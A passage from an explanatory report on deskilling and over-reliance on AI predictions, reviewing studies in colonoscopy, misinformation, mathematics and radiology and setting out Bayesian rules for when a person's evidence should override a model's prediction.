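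The study had no control group of doctors who worked without AI over the same period, and other things changed during it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 of the study's examinations before they introduced AI and 1,382 after. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Sánchez adds that the season could have made a difference. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

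Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, compared with 22.4% of those examined without it in the same months. Before the centres introduced AI, the rate was 28.4%, although chance could explain the difference between that and the 25.3% found with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

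Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The centres switched the system on and off by date, so the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without it, and doctors with decades of experience would hardly lose a skill that way in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, they were making less effort during those examinations.

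In a Norwegian study, neither experienced nor less experienced doctors were significantly worse at finding polyps after AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.

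This result does not rule out deskilling. The margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided performance fell, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though ordinary learning could have hidden a loss there too.

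### Judging the news after talking to a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 67 people from the United States and Britain, who took part in three online sessions over a month. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed those items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

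Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when participants then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from participants mistaking fake items for real ones. Meanwhile, 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting that the chatbot had taught them anything to believing that it had.

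If participants had lost a skill, they should also have done worse at the start of later sessions, two weeks after they last talked to the chatbot. Accuracy on those opening items fell by 6.8 points over the month, which chance could explain. Rani and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the larger fall to fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot. They also cannot rule out boredom or harder items in the last session, because they had no group that judged news for a month without a chatbot.

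The chatbot sometimes gave its verdict straight away and sometimes asked questions first, but the researchers did not assign participants to either approach. They used a language model to label 21 tactics in the conversations and looked for correlations with accuracy. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions were somewhat better at detecting fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). This result was only just statistically significant, and with 21 tactics tested, at least one could easily reach that level by chance. Guiding questions were more strongly correlated with accuracy before the conversation (0.46). People who were already good at detecting fakes may have had different conversations, because the chatbot agreed with right answers and argued against wrong ones. But participants whose chatbot asked how confident they were did worse at detecting fakes afterwards (−0.42).

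### A short session with an assistant

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, two using fraction problems and one using reading comprehension questions. Some participants had an AI assistant for the first part of the session. It already had the solution to every fraction problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

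| Final three problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, although the difference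 in skipping no longer was.

In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in problems solved. If participants would have solved every skipped problem had they tried it, skipping would explain about half of the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder and asking the assistant more tempting. This version of Bainbridge's loop would begin with a loss of patience, before any skill has faded.

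Missed practice may also explain part of the effect. The group without AI worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many people with the assistant copied its answers. Those who copied may have learned less in those ten minutes, but they had not lost the arithmetic they learned at school. Missed practice is a less likely explanation for the reading experiment, because five questions can hardly make an adult a better reader. The experiments are good evidence that AI can reduce effort and practice, but not that it erodes an established skill. The researchers also tested participants immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

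Some longer experiments have tested students. Liu and colleagues cite one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) cites another, by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests weeks later. There is therefore more evidence for a lasting effect on learning than for a lasting loss of skill among experts.

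### What workers and students report

Surveys can cover months or years of ordinary use, but those described here did not test what people could do without AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, collected more than 900 examples of AI use at work from 319 people in jobs such as programming and social work. Participants also reported how much critical thinking each example had involved. Those who trusted the AI's accuracy more reported thinking less critically.

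The survey supports a weaker claim than the headline of Al-Sibai (2025), *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*. Participants described how much they thought about particular tasks. They may have thought less about a task because it was easy or because the AI usually got it right, and either could have been a sensible reason. Lee and colleagues raise Bainbridge's concern that workers who lose routine practice will be "atrophied and unprepared when the exceptions do arise", but did not measure whether this had happened.

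Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported weaker habits. Experience with AI did not seem to prevent this. Students who enjoyed technology, took risks and felt confident with computers were more likely to report weak habits.

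Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens students' habits and weaker habits lead them to use it more. They assume in their statistical model that trust leads to use and that use weakens the habits, but the same correlations could arise if students who already disliked reflecting turned to AI to avoid it. Confident students may also judge their own habits differently from other students. Only repeated measurements of the same students, starting before they used AI heavily, could show whether the heavy use or the weaker habits came first.

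### Skills that may be safe to lose

Losing a skill is not always a bad trade. Suppose a clinic used to find adenomas in 28% of examinations. With AI it now finds them in 34%, but when the AI is off its doctors find them in only 22%. If the AI is on for a share a of examinations, the overall rate is 34a + 22(1 − a), which is higher than 28 when a is more than one half. More generally, the clinic comes out ahead if the share of examinations with AI is greater than

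loss without AI / (gain with AI + loss without AI).

A clinic whose system fails one day a year would therefore detect much more than before, even though its doctors had become worse at working without AI. But the 34% needs to come from doctors who have used AI for years, because a rate from their first month would not reflect any AI errors they later stopped catching. Taken at face value, the Polish figures would not justify using AI at any level, since detection with AI was also below the original rate.

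People can safely give up long division because calculators almost never make mistakes and are nearly always at hand. Giving up a skill is harder to justify when people need it to learn something else. As Liu and colleagues point out, a student who leaves fractions to a machine may not be able to learn algebra. Losing the ability to check predictions is also risky if the system makes serious errors that nobody else is likely to catch.

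Regular use does not necessarily weaken judgement. The loan officer may learn more from 200 difficult applications than from 2,000 mostly easy ones, provided she finds out which loans were repaid, whereas Bainbridge's loop depends on people needing routine cases to stay good at hard ones. How people use AI may matter too. In the second fraction experiment, participants who said they had asked the assistant for hints later solved 76% of the problems alone, while those who said they had asked for answers solved 65%. People who never had the assistant solved 77%.

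This comparison is not conclusive, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who had access but said they did not use it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the group that never had access. Neither group had help from AI, so the gap probably reflects differences between the people. Similar differences could explain why those who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers. Stronger evidence comes from the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which a version of the AI that guided students through problems did less harm to their later performance.

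### What would settle the question

A convincing study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more. The Polish trial assigned examinations by date, so all its doctors used AI and none could serve as a control group. Researchers would need about 800 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, and more to allow for differences between doctors. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without. This would reduce the effect of differences between doctors, but it could miss a lasting loss of skill, because doctors who started with AI would carry the loss into their period without it.

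The researchers would need to test both groups without AI before the study, at the end, and again several weeks after the AI group had stopped using it. Doctors whose performance recovered as soon as they knew someone was scoring them had probably been making less effort, while those who recovered only after weeks of practice had probably lost some skill. The choice of comparison group also matters. *Althea* (2026) tests two forms of AI help with fact-checking against two baselines, one of which involves no fact-checking. Such a baseline can help distinguish people who get worse from people who merely miss out on practice.

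The tests should also include wrong predictions. Rani and colleagues removed the news items that their chatbot had misjudged, and Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the solutions to the fraction problems, so neither team could measure how well people caught AI errors. The colonoscopy researchers counted what doctors found with and without AI, but not how often they found a growth that the AI had missed. It is still unknown whether years of reliance make users less likely to catch AI errors.

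## Weighing a prediction against other information

A user who can still judge a case for herself must decide how much weight to give her own judgement relative to the prediction. Suppose a small joinery firm applies for a loan and the bank's model predicts that the firm will repay. The loan officer could work through the decision in eight steps.

1. Ask what the model predicted and from which data. "Will repay" might mean that the firm repays in full, or only that it misses no payment in the first year. The model may have used the firm's accounts up to last December and nothing later.
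2. Find the model's record on similar cases. She needs to know how often small firms repaid after the model predicted that they would. Its accuracy across all the bank's customers, most of whom may be salaried homeowners, is a poor guide to joiners.
3. Start from the base rate. If 80% of small firms repay, her estimate is 80% before she reads anything about this one.
4. Form an independent estimate, preferably before seeing the prediction. Afterwards she can't tell how much of the estimate is her own.
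5. List what she knows that the model does not. She may have heard that the hotel chain that buys most of the firm's furniture has just cancelled its contract. The firm's short credit history does not belong on the list if the model already used it.
6. Combine the evidence, moving the estimate further for strong evidence than for weak.
7. Decide. The probability does not settle this alone, because a bad loan may cost the bank more than a good loan refused.
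8. Record the prediction, her own estimate, the reason for any override and, later, whether the firm repaid. For firms she refuses, the last entry will stay blank.

Few decisions justify all this work, but the bank can do the second and third steps once for all small firms and give every loan officer the results.

Those two steps overlap, so a user can easily count the base rate twice. Suppose 80 of every 100 small firms repay. The model predicts repayment for 72 of those 80 and for 8 of the 20 that default, so 72 of its 80 predictions of repayment are right, or 90%. That figure already includes the base rate, and the officer should not lower it again because a fifth of small firms default. She does need to adjust it if the base rate has changed since the bank compiled the record. In a recession in which only half of small firms repay, the same model would predict repayment for 45 of the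 50 that repay and 20 of the 50 that default. Only 69% of its predictions of repayment would be right, because the base rate has changed, as it did when the alarm that worked well in a hospital was usually false in a clinic.

### How strong a warning sign must be

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment in the sixth step. In its odds form, it is

odds that the prediction is wrong, given the sign = odds before the sign × (frequency of the sign in wrong cases / frequency of the sign in right cases).

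The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the sign points to an error.

When the model predicts that a firm will repay, it is right 90% of the time, so the odds that it is wrong are 1:9. Suppose the firm had lost its main customer in 30% of the cases where this prediction was wrong and in 3% of the cases where it was right. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and for a firm that has lost its main customer, the odds become 10:9. The chance that the prediction is wrong rises from 10% to about 53%.

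Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 predictions that a borrower will repay, 100 are wrong and 900 right. The sign appears in 30 of the wrong predictions and 27 of the right ones. An officer who overrides the model in all 57 cases corrects 30 errors but also overturns 27 correct predictions, which raises accuracy from 90% to 90.3%. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the sign barely justifies an override.

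If the sign were slightly weaker, the officer should accept the prediction. If firms had lost their main customer in 20% of the wrong cases, the likelihood ratio would be about 6.7 and the chance of an error about 43%. Overriding would catch 20 errors but reject 27 right predictions, so accuracy would fall to 89.3%. Many people would probably override here because the sign is almost seven times as common when the model is wrong, but that isn't enough to justify overriding a model that is right nine times as often as it is wrong.

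When the two mistakes are equally harmful, an override is justified only if the likelihood ratio is greater than p / (1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. The ratio must exceed 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Two signs that are too weak separately can together justify an override if they are independent of each other. If each has a likelihood ratio of 4, their combined ratio is 16, which raises the chance that a model with 90% accuracy is wrong from 10% to 64%.

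The threshold for refusing a loan moves when the two possible mistakes have unequal costs, as in the cost-loss rule. If a default costs the bank €10,000 and refusing a good borrower costs it €2,000 in lost profit, the officer should refuse whenever the chance of default is above one in six. Both signs would then justify a refusal, but the model's ordinary error rate of 10% is below the threshold.

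The 30% and the 20% are the weak point of the calculation. In a branch that has seen 20 wrong predictions, the difference between them is six cases against four, which could easily be chance. An officer will rarely know a likelihood ratio well enough to settle a borderline case. When a sign is borderline, she would do better to find out more, for example by asking the firm which other customers it has, and to override the prediction only when a sign clears the threshold by a wide margin.

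### Base-rate neglect

People often skip the third step. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common an outcome is once there is evidence about the particular case. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A recruiter predicting whether a new manager will stay for three years tends to judge by the CV without asking what share of managers in that field stay that long. Doctors make the same mistake with tests. In an example that von Felten and colleagues use, only about 7% of women with a positive mammogram have breast cancer, because just 1% of those screened have it. Physicians often answer 80%, which is the test's sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects).

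Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI is a form of base-rate neglect. In their account, users should treat an AI system's output as one piece of evidence and combine it with how likely the outcome was beforehand. Some users instead mistake the system's sensitivity for the probability that its output is right. Others unknowingly assume that both answers were equally likely beforehand. Both errors lead users to follow alarms about rare conditions far too often.

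Unlike measures based on accuracy, this account can be applied when the right answer can't be checked. An observer may never be able to verify whether an employee deserved a promotion, but can still ask whether the manager considered anything besides the system's score. The account is less convincing as a general explanation of over-reliance, because people also followed a chatbot's wrong answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle, which has no base rate to neglect. Calibrated probabilities also already include the base rate, so a user who accepts a system's calibrated figure has not ignored the base rate. Mikhaylova and colleagues offer a theory and a design but no experiment of their own.

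*Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, reanalyses data from an experiment on forensic decisions. It concludes that the faulty reasoning may vary from case to case rather than being a stable trait of particular people. It also suggests that making an AI system more accurate could worsen over-reliance if users mistake its accuracy for the probability that a given prediction is right. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, a system that is right about 99% of both the sick and the healthy will still be wrong in about nine alarms out of ten, but users who hear "99% accurate" may stop checking. Still, a system that clears 99% of healthy people raises about 10 false alarms per 1,000 people, while one that clears 90% raises about 100. The more accurate system might therefore cause less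 harm in total, even if users accept a larger share of its errors.

Von Felten and colleagues tested the link more directly by asking 46 people without medical training to diagnose fictional patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with AI advice. Before starting, participants read that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Each participant used two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and one trained mostly on dengue. The researchers picked the cases so that both models were wrong half the time.

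Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed model raised them by more than half. As the trials went on, participants using the skewed model also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice, so they seem to have learned its pattern. Von Felten and colleagues call this a compound bias, in which a fault in the model strengthens a fault in human judgement. But the participants' response may have been reasonable, since nobody told them which diagnoses were right, and someone who sees a screening tool repeatedly report dengue might wonder whether there is an outbreak.

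The same experiment is poor evidence that base-rate neglect causes over-reliance in particular. Participants initially chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had not ignored its rarity. With the skewed model, most of them relied on the advice too little. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. They seem to have noticed a problem with the model and discounted its good advice along with the bad.

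### Counting the same evidence twice

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that does the Bayesian calculation for the user. She enters her own diagnosis and its probability, sees the AI prediction with its error rates, and then the combined probability. The calculation works only if her estimate and the prediction are based on different evidence.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 30% chance that the patient has the condition. An AI system analyses the same image and also gives 30%. If both estimates are based on the shadow, the chance is still about 30%. But if she treats the system's figure as new evidence, she will multiply her own odds of 3:7 by nearly four, because the system's odds, also 3:7, are nearly four times the base-rate odds of 1:9. Her estimate will then rise to 62%.

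Doctors make this mistake even after a warning. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection. In the last three cases, each doctor saw the result of a dipstick urine test and the output of an AI tool, and the two always agreed. Half the doctors read that the tool had not used the dipstick result, while the others read on every screen that it had.

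For some of these doctors, a positive result from the tool had a likelihood ratio of 3 and a positive dipstick had a ratio of 2. The tool's positive result should therefore raise a 50% chance of infection to 75%. An independent positive dipstick would raise it further to 86%, but a dipstick the tool had already used should leave it at 75%. Across all the cases, doctors who reasoned by Bayes' rule would have moved their estimates 7.3 percentage points less when the tool had used the dipstick. The real doctors moved theirs by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the tool had used it, with a margin of error of about three points. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics when a positive AI result came with a redundant positive dipstick than when they saw an equally informative AI result alone.

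In an earlier part of the experiment, these doctors tended to give AI too little weight. Huang and colleagues showed some of them a dipstick result and others an AI result with the same stated accuracy. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less for the AI tool, and about a third of them largely ignored it. They also did not recognize that its negative results were more informative than its positive ones. A positive result should have doubled the odds of infection, and a negative one should have cut them to a third. On average, doctors multiplied the odds by about 1.8 after a positive result and divided them by about 1.8 after a negative one. Doctors who saw the dipstick result did give more weight to a negative, probably because medical training teaches them that a dipstick is better at ruling an infection out than at confirming one. The cases were hypothetical and the paper has not been peer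 reviewed, but the comparison between the two sources is unusually clean.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the same combination of errors among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI system did not have. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, although the system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions helped when it was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. (The researchers judged every diagnosis against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

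Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how people update their beliefs. A radiologist who only gave the AI prediction too little weight would still benefit from it, because her assessment would move in the right direction. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of what she saw in the image can move her assessment too far or in the wrong direction, and do worse than she would have without it. The model that best fitted the data included both errors.

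People can give an AI prediction too little weight because they underestimate the system or because they overestimate their own evidence, and these errors need different remedies. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher reported that overconfidence in one's own information explained most of the departure from Bayes' rule in a study of fact-checking. Users with this overconfidence need to see how accurate their own past judgments were, because telling them how accurate the AI system is would not correct it.

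A doctor can avoid double counting by asking which inputs the model used and leaving them out when she weighs her other evidence against the prediction. This is hard when the inputs include traces of her own judgement, as with the sepsis score that rose after a doctor ordered antibiotics. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers could help by building a tool that either combines all the evidence without displaying the separate results or uses only evidence the doctor does not have.

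### Meehl's broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a clear case for overriding a prediction. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the prediction. The formula's designer isn't at fault, because such injuries are too rare to appear in the data.

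Meehl's 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones across about twenty studies, and the statistical ones usually did at least as well. He meant the broken leg example partly as a warning, since people who are free to override a formula tend to find too many exceptions. A real broken leg is a fact that anyone can verify, that the formula does not include, and that almost settles the question. The joinery firm's lost contract is less decisive. A feeling that the owner is unreliable is weaker still, unless the officer has kept a record of how such feelings turned out.

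The clinical history in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows that people often have useful information that a model lacks, but they may not use it well. Businesses have been able to test this on a large scale because they forecast sales of the same products every month and soon learn how much they sold.

### Managers' adjustments to demand forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods commonly use software to forecast demand, and their planners then adjust the forecasts to allow for events such as promotions. Most of these programs are simpler than modern AI systems, but the planners face the same problem. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* reports that planners changed 75% of the forecasts on average in the companies it covers. The figure was 91% at a food manufacturer and only about 8% at a retailer. But four forecasters at the retailer had more than 26,000 forecasts to make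 each week, so each of them still changed about 500. In a 40-hour week, that leaves under five minutes per change.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts to find out whether adjusting them was worthwhile. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

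Meehl's argument fits the difference between large and small adjustments. A planner who raises a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,500 usually has a definite reason, such as a promotion the software does not know about. If sales come to 1,400, she has cut the error from 400 to 100. A planner who changes 1,000 to 1,030 probably has no such reason and may be reacting to noise in last month's sales. But the size of an adjustment is only a rough sign of how good the information behind it is. Planners told to make only large changes might just make larger mistakes.

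Fildes and colleagues attribute the weak upward adjustments to a general bias towards optimism. Another possible cause is that planners mix up the sixth and seventh steps. If running out costs more than having stock left over, the company should order more than it expects to sell. A planner who achieves this by inflating the forecast makes the forecast less accurate, even if the order is sensible, and a colleague who adds a safety margin to the inflated figure will order too much.

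### Combinations of people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covered a wider range of work than demand planning. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

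People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI system, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI system, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 when the AI system was better.

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this. The AI system was right 73% of the time on both, and the screen looked the same.

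| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for overruling the system. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments did not manipulate people's skill, but it is consistent with the medical experiments in which experienced readers caught more errors.

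Comparison with the better of the two is a demanding test, and the baseline may be slightly too high because picking whichever scored higher in a given experiment partly rewards luck. In most of the experiments, people chose between fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision. Such experiments may often have given people only the information the AI system had, leaving them no additional facts with which to correct its predictions.

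The pattern has continued since generative AI arrived. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI system alone.

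AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, as a sanity check, so individual figures may be wrong. The overall result agrees with the earlier manual analysis, which makes a serious error in it less likely. The update excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are more relevant to a risk score.

Both analyses imply that adding a human reviewer to a model that outperforms her will, on average, somewhat reduce accuracy in ordinary cases. They don't imply that a bank or hospital should remove its staff whenever a model is more accurate, because both measure performance on a set task and neither covers what happens when the patients change or an input breaks. An organisation that keeps the reviewer for these rare failures should know that it is accepting this loss of accuracy, and should check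 that she catches the failures.

### AI against human forecasters

People might expect to keep an advantage over AI in forecasting world events, such as elections and wars, because every situation is partly new and much of the evidence is in the news. Researchers compare forecasters using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of something that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

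ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts by language models and people on the same questions. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The models were already more accurate than the median forecast of a group of ordinary people. The institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, but developers have released much stronger models since the report, so the best model may now be more accurate than the superforecasters.

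For most users, whether a model forecasts better than they do matters more than how it compares with superforecasters. A manager trying to predict whether a strike will close a port next month is probably a worse forecaster than a good model, so she should depart from its figure only for a specific reason, such as something the port told her that morning. She should also check which sources the model used. If it based its forecast on betting odds, averaging its figure with those odds counts them twice.

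### When to defer and when to scrutinise

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the relative accuracy of the person and the AI system, and on how far their errors differ. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) set out four zones that match deference or scrutiny to these two factors. The invented figures in the table show why both matter. In every row, the AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong.

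| Person's errors alone | Overlap with the AI system's 10 errors | Disagreements | Who is right when they disagree | Best possible result together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | All 10 are also the person's errors | 20 | AI in all 20 | 90 right |
| 30 | None | 40 | AI in 30, person in 10 | 100 right |
| 5 | All 5 are also the AI's errors | 5 | Person in all 5 | 95 right |
| 5 | None | 15 | Person in 10, AI in 5 | 100 right |

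If the person is less accurate than the system and makes all of its mistakes as well as her own, she should defer to it. Overriding it can only add errors, and her agreement with its 10 wrong predictions is falsely reassuring. If she is less accurate but makes different mistakes, she could in principle catch every one of the system's errors, but she is wrong in three out of four disagreements. She should therefore follow the system unless she knows a relevant fact it didn't take into account, such as a broken leg.

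If a person is more accurate than the AI system and it shares her errors, she gains nothing from it and can keep her own judgement. If their errors differ, scrutinising its predictions helps most, because each can correct the other. The bird experiment seems to have been close to this second case, since people who were right 81% of the time alone could hardly have reached 90% with a system that shared all their mistakes.

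Real errors partly overlap, and the table assumes that someone can resolve each disagreement correctly. That is hard, and the radiologists could not do it reliably. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, the best option for most patients would be a diagnosis from either the radiologist alone or the AI system alone, depending on the system's prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their update that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. They warn that this is only an association, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

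To place a task in one of the four zones, an organisation needs to know how often, and on which cases, its staff are right without the AI system. Few will have these figures, since staff who see every prediction leave no record of what they would have decided alone. A hospital could collect them by asking doctors, in a random sample of cases, to write down a diagnosis before they see the prediction. It would have to repeat this when the model, the patients or the doctors' skills change.

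## Displays and work routines that prompt checking

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before she sees the prediction has to examine the case herself, so she may be more likely to notice when the prediction is wrong. Designers have tried to get the same effect with explanations, confidence scores, delays, warnings and second opinions from other models. People sometimes made more accurate decisions in experiments with these methods, but some of the gains came only from following the system more often.

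### Early experiments

Designers first hoped that showing a system's reasons would help people catch its errors. If a model approves a loan because of a firm's long credit history, a loan officer who knows that the firm opened last year can object. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks that included logical reasoning and judging the sentiment of texts. According to Mishra and colleagues, the explanations led people to accept more of the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

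In the same year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos instead tried to keep people from accepting AI suggestions too quickly, an approach called cognitive forcing. They asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to request the AI suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to decide first and could then revise their answer. Romeo and Conti (2025) report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that these participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw ordinary explanations or a measure of uncertainty, and did about as well when the suggestion was right. But participants preferred the ordinary displays. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from cognitive forcing.

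In experiments with 731 people solving mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Finding the way out of a large maze may take minutes, for example, but seeing whether a suggested route crosses a wall takes seconds. By contrast, a paragraph arguing that a used car is fairly priced does not make the claim easier to check, because the buyer still has to find out what the car is worth.

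### Labels, reasons and highlighting

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what written reasons add to a bare answer. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise mentions something specific, such as the student's effort, while "good job" is too vague. Each participant judged 20 examples with each of five displays. A GPT-4 system supplied the labels, and the researchers chose the examples so that it was right on 16 of every 20. The table combines the two groups' results.

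| Display | Follow rate | Catch rate | Accuracy | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 47% | 71% | 7 |
| Label only | 83% | 29% | 72% | 6–7 |
| Label and written reasoning | 86% | 23% | 74% | 10–12 |
| Label and highlighted words | 85% | 28% | 73% | 11–13 |
| Label, reasoning and highlighting | 88% | 22% | 75% | 12 |

Participants in the first row never saw the label, so their rates measure how often their own answers happened to match a correct label or differ from an incorrect one. Following every label would have given 80% accuracy.

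Written reasoning led people to follow the AI's labels more often, whether the labels were right or wrong. Highlighting had no significant effect on how often people followed right or wrong labels, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Written reasoning added about five seconds to each judgement, or about eight minutes per 100. With it, people got one or two more answers right per 100, but that difference could be due to chance.

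The label seems to have discouraged independent thought more than the reasons did. The follow and catch rates add up to 124 without AI and 112 with the label alone, so people used less of their own knowledge once they had seen an answer. The system was nine or ten points more accurate than they were, but it raised their accuracy by only about two points.

The tutors rejected more labels, both correct and incorrect, than the other participants and were less accurate overall. In the medical experiments, by contrast, experienced readers caught more errors without rejecting more correct output. But the tutors were no better than the others at judging praise without AI (70% against 71%), so in this task they had no extra skill to help them decide which labels to reject.

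### Why reasons can increase over-reliance

People may treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Their model was originally 98% accurate, but they altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong on half the cars. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had pushed the model's prediction up or down.

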